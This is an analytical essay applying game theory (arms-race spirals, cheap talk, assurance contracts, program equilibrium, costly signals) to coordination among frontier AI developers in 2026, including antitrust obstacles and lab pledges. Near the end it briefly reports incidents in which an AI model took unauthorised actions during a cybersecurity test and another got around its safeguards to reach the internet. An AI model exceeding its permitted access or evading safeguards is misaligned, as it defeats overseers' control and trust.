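Suppose m is 1, d is 100 and the cost k is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. Then 1 government in 80, or 1.25 percent, is certain to build. That small chance leads governments with costs up to 2.2 to build too, which raises the total to 2.8 percent. Governments with costs up to 3.8 then build as well, and the total reaches 4.7 percent. After ten such steps about half of all governments build, and after fourteen all of them do. An arms race is certain, although almost every government would prefer to avoid one.

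Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever

F(k) × d ≥ k for every possible k,

where F(k) is the probability that a government's cost is k or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that every government would build if it expected all governments with lower costs to build. When the condition holds, any chance of a committed builder, however small, makes an arms race the only equilibrium.

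The condition fails when governments with low costs are rare enough. Suppose only 2 percent have costs below 60. A government with a cost of 60 then expects to lose about 2 by staying unarmed, even if every government with a lower cost builds. It therefore stays unarmed, and the spiral stops. The spiral also can't develop if everyone knows how reluctant one of the two governments is.

In a global game, both sides estimate the same danger, so a public report on it can help. The two governments' costs are unrelated in this model, so even if Washington and Beijing accepted the same assessment of AI's dangers, each could still be unsure how much the other valued national prestige or disliked the expense of a race.

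#### How messages sort the governments

Now suppose that both governments can say either "Hawk" or "Dove" before they decide. The obvious code, in which aggressive governments say Hawk and peaceful ones say Dove, does not work. The rival would arm against a Hawk, so an aggressive government would rather pass as a Dove. Baliga and Sjöström find a less obvious code that does work. With the numbers above, their equations give these groups:

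| Group | Cost of building | Share of governments | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 12 | 15% | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | 12 to 17 | 7% | Hawk | Holds back if the rival also says Hawk, otherwise builds |
| Normal | Above 17 | 78% | Dove | Holds back if the rival also says Dove, otherwise builds |

Very tough governments say Dove because they want the rival to stay unarmed. Normal governments say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more arms races. Fairly tough governments are willing to hold back but are less willing than normal governments to risk being the only one unarmed. They say Hawk because it lets them predict what the rival will do. If the rival also says Hawk, it is fairly tough too, and both hold back. If the rival says Dove, both build.

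Once the fairly tough governments have identified themselves, the rest can trust each other more. A normal government that hears Dove is 84 percent confident that its rival is also normal, which is enough for it to hold back. Without the messages, the fairly tough would have built out of fear of the very tough, and normal governments would have built out of fear of both.

In this example, neither government builds in 62 percent of cases, whereas without talk both always build. In another 23 percent, a very tough government builds alone, and in the remaining 15 percent both build. Arms races become rare only if committed builders are very rare. If m is 0.1, so that 1 government in 800 is committed, neither side builds in 85 percent of cases. If 1 in 8,000 is committed, neither builds in 95 percent. Each side can also ignore the other's messages, and then both always build, as they do without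 talk.

Baliga and Sjöström show that whenever talk prevents some arms races, committed builders will sometimes arm against peaceful rivals, because they have no reason to reveal themselves in talks. Normal governments accept this risk because an arms race is otherwise certain. On average, every type of government does better with talk than without it.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each strategy. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany, intending to build warships only if Germany did not cooperate. Germany took a hawkish line and the arms race continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, but did not intend to keep his word. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later negotiated successful arms control agreements with it. The examples fit the model but don't test it, since historians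 can only infer what each leader wanted.

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a simplified version with 160 people in Birmingham, who each played once. A computer randomly made each player a committed builder (10 percent chance), fairly aggressive (40 percent) or normal (50 percent). Without communication, 26 of 40 players built when the multiplier condition held and 22 of 40 built when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When players could exchange free-form messages first, only 3 of 40 built in each case.

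Talk therefore worked at least as well as the theory predicts, but the spiral was weaker than predicted. In theory, all 40 players would build when the multiplier condition held and they could not talk. The players could write whatever they liked, so the result does not show that they used the Hawk and Dove code. A committed builder also gave up only about a pound by not building, so keeping a promise to a stranger cost little.

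### Why AI leaders do not just agree to stop

Grace wrote in April 2026, and by September all four leaders had publicly backed a slowdown, but they have not stopped racing. Grace is right that the game theory of arms races does not make agreement impossible. Talk can greatly reduce the chance of a race if the players are in an assurance game, and players who are already racing have less to lose by trying it.

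One explanation the theory does support is that at least one leader is in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who privately puts the shared harm at 10 would gain by racing while rivals held back. That leader would also want those rivals to slow down, and so would have good reason to warn of the danger and call for a pause. Public statements about the risks of AI are therefore weak evidence that a leader would honour an agreement.

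Confidence also falls as the number of developers grows. Suppose that promises between AI companies were as reliable as those in Barcelona, where 94 percent of senders kept them. If the four leaders' companies were the only ones that mattered and decided independently, each could be 83 percent confident that the other three would hold back, just above the 80 percent threshold. With six developers, confidence would fall to 73 percent and restraint would no longer be rational. Grace asks whether the leaders couldn't win over the other people they need, but each additional promise might also fail.

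AI developers may also want different agreements. A company in the lead would presumably like everyone to stop now, while those behind it would like time to catch up. Farrell and Rabin compare this kind of problem to a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a boxing match. Ellingsen and Östling report an experiment with such a game in which pairs coordinated 48 percent of the time without messages, 95 percent when one player could announce a plan, and 55 percent when both could. One detailed proposal that the others can accept might therefore achieve more than several competing ones, although it would probably favour whoever wrote it.

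The timing of a promise also matters. AI companies are already racing, and they order chips and build data centres long before they use them. A company that promises restraint after making such plans resembles the senders in Barcelona who had chosen before they wrote their message, so its rivals have reason to ask whether it has already decided to race.

Grace asks whether the problem with China is that none of the chief executives has the leader's phone number. A call could help if the Chinese government would rather hold back and doubts only that the Americans would do the same. But a chief executive can't promise restraint on behalf of the US government or American competitors. A call also couldn't rule out that one of the governments would race regardless of what the other did.

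Baliga and Sjöström point out that promises will not remove the danger of false alarms from an unreliable warning system, as in Schelling's model. Two governments could sincerely promise restraint, and one could still start racing because it mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret AI project.

Grace also thinks such capable people could probably work out the details of verification and policing. They might well, but an agreement with inspections and penalties is not cheap talk, because the parties would not have to rely on each other's word.

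## Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

In the running example at c = 20, a country needs to be 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, because it loses 16 if it holds back alone. It can avoid this risk by committing to hold back only if its rival makes the same commitment.

### Four kinds of commitment

An *unconditional commitment* obliges a party to hold back regardless of what others do. A *conditional pledge* is a promise to hold back if and only if named others do too. An *assurance contract* binds its signatories only once enough parties have signed. A *dominant assurance contract* also pays the signatories a bonus if too few parties sign.

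The table shows what a country gets from each when c = 20, assuming both countries race whenever no agreement takes effect. The bonus in the last row is 2.

| Commitment | Rival joins in | Rival does not | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | 60 | 24 | 80% |
| Conditional pledge | 60 | 40 | Very little, if it can see what the rival does |
| Assurance contract | 60 | 40 | Very little |
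| Dominant assurance contract | 60 | 42 | None |

An unconditional commitment may be enough to persuade a rival not to race if the rival also puts the harm at 20. But a rival that puts the harm at 10 will race anyway, and the committed country can't respond.

Signing an assurance contract carries no such risk. If signing lowers a country's payoff by 1, through legal fees or political trouble, it is worthwhile as long as the rival is more than 5 percent likely to sign, because the possible gain is 20. An enforceable contract helps even in a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 10, a country would do best by racing alone, for a payoff of 66, but the contract rules that out. The country gets 60 if the contract takes effect and 50 if it doesn't, so it signs if the rival is more than 10 percent likely to sign.

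The advantage is larger with more developers. In the earlier example of six developers at c = 20, each had to be about 96 percent likely to hold back before restraint was rational for the others. With a contract that needs all six signatures and costs 1 to sign, each has to be only 55 percent likely to sign.

Conditional pledges have a weakness that contracts avoid. If two countries each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both hold back or both race. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out this problem in *A commitment folk theorem*, along with a worse one, that two pledges can be impossible to keep together. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

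AI companies can each pledge to slow down if the others do, and all keep racing without breaking their word. An assurance contract resolves this deadlock because it takes effect once enough companies sign, and a company can sign without slowing down first.

### Assurance contracts

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A lower dike would be useless. The table gives one resident's payoff under three rules.

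| Rule | Nobody helps | Resident helps alone | Only the others help | Everyone helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | −100 | 950 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign up | 0 | 0 | 950 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Without a contract, a resident has two reasons to stay at home. If the others stay at home too, helping is wasted effort, and if the others help, the dike gets built anyway. The second rule removes the risk of wasted effort, and the third also removes the chance of a free ride. AI developers in an assurance game have only the first reason not to cooperate, while those in a prisoner's dilemma have both.

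Even under the third rule, the town may not get its dike. A resident who expects one neighbour to stay away has no reason to walk to the town hall, and if everyone expects this, nobody goes. Requiring unanimity also lets one person block the project. If six developers are each 95 percent likely to sign, independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 26 percent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and several never have.

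A lower quorum would make agreement easier but could leave the signatories exposed to a developer that doesn't sign. If a single racer causes the full harm and gains an advantage over everyone who holds back, a contract among five of the six developers leaves all five in the same position as a country that holds back alone. A contract can safely omit a developer only if that developer is too far behind to cause the harm or gain the advantage.

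#### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract is meant to prevent failures caused by pessimism. In the example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs $800, or $80 each. An entrepreneur offers to provide it if all ten sign. If anyone refuses, nobody pays and everyone who signed gets a $5 bonus.

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
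|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | $20 | $5 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so a person who expects others to refuse still signs. If everyone reasons this way, the contract succeeds and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. Tabarrok, Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas have since tested refund bonuses in laboratory experiments, and Tabarrok reports in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that the bonuses work.

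The contract is less reliable when the organiser does not know how much each person values the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the contract that earns the organiser the most succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum.

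A government or foundation that offered bonuses to AI developers would face the same difficulty, since it can't observe how dangerous each developer thinks racing is. If five of six developers signed and the last refused, the sponsor would pay five bonuses and the race would continue. But the bonus only needs to exceed the cost of signing, which is far less than the value of winning the race.

### Insurance and voting

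In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) proposes two other ways to start cooperation. The paper's main example is the slow adoption of secure methods for routing internet traffic. A network that adopts one early pays for it but gains little security until many others adopt it too.

In the first mechanism, an insurer promises to pay anyone who adopts the method slightly more than the cost of adoption if too few others adopt it. In the running example, a country that holds back alone gives up 16. Suppose it can insure against this loss with a policy that costs 0.5 and pays 17 if the rival races.

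| Choice at c = 20 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 56 | 40 |
| Hold back with insurance | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Hold back without insurance | 60 | 24 |

Whatever its rival does, each country does better by holding back with insurance than by racing, so neither races. Once each realises that the other will not race, it no longer needs the policy and saves the premium. The offer of insurance is therefore enough to make both hold back, and the insurer never sells a policy or pays a claim.

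This insurance does not work in a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 10, an insured country gets 59.5 against a restrained rival but could get 66 by racing. The insurer must also be able to pay, and Avramopoulos notes that it might have to commit a large budget even if the money is never spent. A government could perhaps insure a company against losing a few months of sales, but nobody could compensate the United States or China for losing a decisive military advantage.

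The second mechanism is a vote. If every player votes for cooperation, the votes become binding and anyone who breaks the commitment incurs a penalty. If even one player does not, nobody is bound. A player can therefore vote in favour, cooperate if the vote passes and otherwise carry on as before, without ever doing worse than by refusing to take part. In the running example, no penalty is necessary at c = 20, because breaking the agreement lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 56. At c = 10, the penalty has to exceed 6.

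Avramopoulos compares this mechanism to Kickstarter, which collects the money pledged to a project only if the pledges reach a target. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, since one player's vote changes nothing if somebody else is not voting. But the equilibrium is weak, because a player loses nothing by switching to vote in favour. The mechanism also keeps secret who voted. A company could use such a ballot to find out whether all its rivals were willing to slow down, without first revealing that it was willing to do so itself.

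Both mechanisms require enforceable commitments, a third party that can measure what each player invests in cooperation, and a way to check afterwards who cooperated. Avramopoulos suggests that internet providers could punish a violator by slowing its traffic. Chip makers and cloud companies might be able to punish an AI developer in a similar way, if they could tell that it had broken its commitment.

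### When each side can read the other's commitment

A conditional commitment can produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each player can read the other's commitment before it takes effect. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that chooses on the player's behalf and can read the other program's text. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

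At c = 10, two countries that submit this program both hold back and get 60. A country that submits any other program makes its rival race, so the most it can get is 50. Neither gains by changing its program, although either would gain by racing if its rival's restraint were unconditional.

Requiring an exact match makes the arrangement fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one comma would race. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that occasionally cooperates without checking. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program's response to itself and copies the result. This lets differently written programs cooperate.

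Kalai and colleagues give an example without computers. Two divorcing spouses face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive, and each can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better. When both spouses do so, they cooperate. The arrangement avoids circular promises because each lawyer responds to the other's type rather than the other's actions.

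Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can support any outcome of a two-player game that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. That includes very unequal outcomes, so the players still have to agree on which commitments to make. Ordinary talk can help them agree, just as a buyer and a seller usually manage to sign the same contract because they discuss it first.

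The result holds only if each side can see what the other has committed to. Suppose c = 10 and country 1 claims to have submitted the conditional program but actually submitted one that always races. If country 2 cannot read the program and believes the claim, country 1 gets 66 and country 2 gets 34. Both can foresee this, so both race. At c = 20, country 2 has to be 80 percent confident that the claim is true, just as it did when it relied on a promise.

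Economists have disagreed about whether hidden commitments have any effect. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that giving secret instructions to an agent could not really change the equilibrium of a game. In 1993, Fershtman and Kalai argued that it sometimes could, under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

Rival AI developers could read each other's published contracts as easily as Tennenholtz's programs read each other, but the contracts would not reveal whether a signatory is running a secret training project.

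### What AI developers have promised

In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer also depended on systems for checking compliance, which Anthropic said it would help build. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but its own offer did not specify these.

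The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked only for tools, followed in July. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers that thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough.

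In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would immediately admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

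Campaigners have tried to get more definite promises. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to press Hassabis to promise a halt if the other major developers agreed to one. Trazzi was asking for less than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on all labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Felstead notes that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

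President Trump and technology executives announced the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safeguards, in September 2026. KLIF's *Zuckerberg, Musk And Pichai Sign ‘Morally Binding’ AI Safety Pledge* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

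| Statement | Whom it commits | What triggers it | Who judges | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, June | Anthropic, loosely | Working verification and a slowdown by other frontier developers | Anthropic, by default | Damage to its reputation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Outside evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing further | Mainly the evaluators | Damage to reputation |
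| Replies on slowing down, September | Nobody | Not stated | Nobody | Charges of insincerity |
| The pledge campaigners want | Any company whose head makes it | A halt by the other major developers | Not stated | Damage to reputation |
| White House Accord, with the December terms | Six companies | Fixed dates | Auditors whom the companies hire | Public and political pressure |

The Accord comes closest to an assurance contract, because named rivals accepted the same duties and deadlines. But the December terms concern safety teams and audits and would not stop any company from racing. Anthropic's offer concerns the pace of development but lacks a deadline, a list of rivals and an independent judge. None of these statements specifies when a developer would have to slow down.

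### Clauses that pass racing on

Some companies' safety policies contain the opposite kind of condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

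The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Clauses that let a developer drop its safeguards when a rival does can spread racing from one developer to another, much as conditional pledges spread restraint. Suppose six developers each have a 4 percent chance in a given year of dropping their safeguards for their own reasons. If each acts independently, all six will almost never do so in the same year. If each also follows any rival that does, the chance that all six will rises to 22 percent. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival would limit the decline in safeguards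 but not prevent it.

Anthropic's reasoning matches the assumption in the RAND model that one racer causes as much harm as two. If a second racer adds substantially to the harm, the argument for following the first is weaker. The argument may also be wrong if companies copy each other, since one company's decision to lower safeguards could then lead several others to do the same.

These clauses could also deter racing. Tennenholtz's program works because a player that defects knows its rival will defect too. At c = 10, a company that expects its rivals to keep their safeguards can expect 66 from dropping its own, but only 50 if they will respond immediately. The clauses can deter a company only if it knows about them and believes its rivals would notice that it had dropped its safeguards. In both policies, the developer decides whether a rival has triggered the clause, so a false alarm could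 start the race that the clause might otherwise deter.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that try to write a better contract may violate the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as such an agreement.

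The risk depends on how much the companies commit themselves. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Effect on a rival's confidence |
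|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Small |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | Larger |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High | Largest |

Felstead assesses the risks in the middle column, and the last column follows from the argument about assurance contracts. The features that would make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement.

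Courts have reason to be suspicious of conditional pledges between competitors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a shop's promise to match any competitor's price is a conditional commitment. If all the shops in a market make this promise, each can safely charge the monopoly price, because none can gain customers by undercutting the rest. AI companies could use conditional pledges in the same way to delay better products and protect their profits.

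An appeal to safety may not be enough. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a global catastrophe, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

A new law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would solve much of the problem, because they could comply without making any agreement with each other. It would also be the common rule that makes several rivals' restraint more reliable at once. Less ambitious options include official guidance on safety agreements and a legal exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks, as an earlier Lawfare article suggests.

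Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination need government support. According to ABC News, Altman has said OpenAI does not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, since a company may slow down on its own but takes a legal risk if it promises a competitor that it will. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Doing so independently would avoid the antitrust problem, but each company would again risk holding back alone.

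### Conditions that may never be met

A company risks nothing by making a conditional pledge if it expects that the condition will never be met. Suppose a pause would lower a company's payoff by 10, and there is a 1 percent chance that all its rivals will verifiably agree to one. The pledge then lowers the company's expected payoff by only 0.1, so a company that wants good publicity will make the pledge whether or not it intends to keep it. Rivals learn almost nothing from such a pledge, just as they learn nothing from a promise of restraint in Aumann's argument.

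Critics said much the same about Anthropic's offer. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company wants to slow down and says there is "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the offer came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public.

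Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay three months later suggests that people can be too sure a condition will never be met, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. A demanding condition is also weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere developer that needs to be 80 percent confident that others will cooperate would insist on verification as firmly as an insincere one looking for an excuse.

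The more restraint a developer offers, the more demanding its condition needs to be. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down together without China as long as they give up no more than their lead. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that for a full pause, he insists on a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Six American companies could meet the condition for a short delay by themselves, so an offer to join such a delay would be harder to make insincerely than an offer to join a worldwide pause.

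A binding contract would test the companies' sincerity better than another statement. An independent organisation could hold a contract for a three-month delay that takes effect only when all six companies have signed. A company that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone would then have little to lose by signing. One that refused would have to explain what was wrong with the terms, because it could no longer say that it was just waiting for the others.

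## Costly signals and repeated dealings

A promise of restraint is weak evidence because developers that intend to break it also gain by making it. A developer's actions can be stronger evidence. It can make a sacrifice so large that only a developer that wanted shared restraint would find it worthwhile, or it can hold back month after month while its rivals watch and respond.

### Building trust by taking risks

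Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can overcome mistrust through *costly signals*, which are sacrifices that a trustworthy state is willing to make and an untrustworthy one is not. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who announced in 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people without waiting for the West to do the same.

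In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain and test a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each state knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether its rival is. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Trustworthy state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Untrustworthy state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
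| **Untrustworthy state defects** | 2 | 0 |

A trustworthy state has the preferences of the assurance game, and an untrustworthy one has those of the prisoner's dilemma.

In a single round, a trustworthy state cooperates only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival is trustworthy too. Suppose the chance is only one in three, so neither would cooperate. Now suppose they play two rounds with the same payoffs, and both treat cooperation in the first round as proof of trustworthiness. The table shows the expected total payoff for each kind of state.

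| Choice in the first round | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Defect | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A trustworthy state that cooperates in the first round breaks even on average in that round. It has a one-in-three chance of finding a trustworthy partner, in which case the two cooperate again in the second round for a payoff of 2 each. An untrustworthy state could cooperate at first to exploit its rival later, but it would give up an equally good chance to exploit it in the first round. So trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, untrustworthy ones defect, and each side learns whether the other is trustworthy.

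If the stakes of the first round are too low, an untrustworthy state will cooperate to set up a more profitable betrayal, and if they are too high, a trustworthy state will not dare to cooperate. With these payoffs and a one-in-three chance that the rival is trustworthy, the first round has to be worth more than two thirds of the second but less than twice as much. With a one-in-ten chance, it has to be worth between a fifth and a quarter of the second. Kydd concludes that some suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other. But the range gets very narrow when trust is low, and real states would have to find it without knowing each other's payoffs.

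Offensive realists, a group of international relations theorists, doubt that states can ever send such signals in practice. They argue that any gesture safe enough for a peaceful state to make is also easy enough for an aggressive state to fake. To test this, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the two-round game at Purdue University. A computer assigned each player to be trustworthy or untrustworthy and told both players the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round's stakes ranged from one fifth to double the second round's.

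The signals worked as Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence of trustworthiness. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 percent, but fewer of them cooperated. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes were between these two levels.

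But the effect was much weaker than predicted. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one in three, pairs in which both players were trustworthy failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. In theory, every such pair should have cooperated at some of those stakes. Pairs that started with more trust also did better, whereas Kydd holds that trustworthy states can reassure each other no matter how much distrust they start with.

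### What a convincing step would cost

The same reasoning applies to the running example if there are two kinds of developer. A worried developer puts the shared harm at 20 and prefers shared restraint, while a sceptical one puts it at 10 and races whatever its rival does. Before choosing, each can take an expensive step that the other sees, such as delaying a model. If the step convinces a worried rival, that rival holds back.

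| | Payoff if the rival races | Payoff if the rival holds back | Value of the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried developer | 40, by racing too | 60, by holding back too | 20 |
| Sceptical developer | 50, by racing too | 66, by racing alone | 16 |

No step can persuade a sceptical rival, so if q is the chance that the rival is worried, a convincing step is worth 20q on average to a worried developer and 16q to a sceptical one. Only a worried developer will take a step that lowers its own payoff by between 16q and 20q, so taking such a step shows that the developer is worried.

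A developer can send a costly signal by accepting a lower chance of being first. First place is worth 80 more than second, so each percentage point the developer gives up lowers its expected payoff by 0.8.

| Chance that the rival is worried (q) | Cost of a convincing step | Equivalent loss in the chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11.2 to 14 | 14 to 17.5 points |
| 50% | 8 to 10 | 10 to 12.5 points |
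| 20% | 3.2 to 4 | 4 to 5 points |

(Above 80 percent, worried developers are confident enough to hold back without any signal.)

This range is narrow. If the step requires slightly too little sacrifice, sceptics take it too, and if it requires slightly too much, nobody takes it. The sacrifice needed to make a step convincing also cancels most of the gain. When q is 50 percent, a step that sacrifices 8 raises a worried developer's expected payoff from 40 to only 42.

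The minimum cost of a convincing step is 80 percent of the maximum a worried developer would accept, which is also the confidence threshold. The ratio between these limits is g ÷ c, where g is a sceptic's gain from its rival's restraint and c is a worried developer's gain. If worried developers put the harm at 40 instead of 20, any step costing between 8 and 20 would be convincing when q is 50 percent. Costly signals therefore work best when developers initially need less confidence in each other.

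A step is also more useful if it is a bigger sacrifice for a sceptic than for a worried developer. In Yoder and Haynes's example, investing in defensive weapons is a real sacrifice for a state that wants to expand, but not for one that doesn't. Similarly, a developer that believes in the danger values the safety work it can do during a delay. If that work is worth 4 to a worried developer and nothing to a sceptic, the band at a q of 50 percent widens from 8–10 to 8–14.

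### Anthropic's unilateral steps

Amodei's November 2026 essay describes several steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next models from November to January so it could better protect their weights and improve their alignment, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, which has delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. As an experiment that it may extend, Anthropic also waits 14 days before using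 a new model to help improve later ones.

Earlier pauses in AI training followed accidents. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. Even a developer sceptical of shared restraint would stop to repair a fault that could lose it customers or bring lawsuits, so such pauses are weak evidence that a company wants shared restraint. Amodei stresses that no incident, or credible concern of one, prompted the November delay, which makes that delay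 stronger evidence.

It is less clear that the delay sets Anthropic back enough. In the running example, when q is 50 percent, the delay would have to lower Anthropic's chance of being first by at least 10 percentage points. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If AGI is a few months away, six weeks could well lower Anthropic's chance by that much. If it is several years away, Anthropic has plenty of time to make up the loss.

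Anthropic may also recover some of the cost. Better protection against theft is commercially valuable, a better-aligned model is a better product, and a reputation for caution attracts staff. If a delay costs 9 but brings in 5 through such benefits, the net cost is 4, which a sceptic would accept for an expected gain of 8. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters story cited by Parekh, although other factors could have moved the price.

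#### The advantage of being ahead

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is already winning the race, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Anthropic was not worried enough to delay going public. The article came out in September, so it does not cover the later delay, which has an obvious cost. But its point about the leader's interests still matters, because a company three months ahead can give up six weeks and remain in front, and rules that slow everyone equally would preserve its lead.

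In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows. A pause by the leader may therefore show only that it is willing to slow down while ahead. If Anthropic paused while ahead, OpenAI could not conclude that Anthropic would also hold back after falling behind. OpenAI would need to know that before joining an agreement that might change which company leads.

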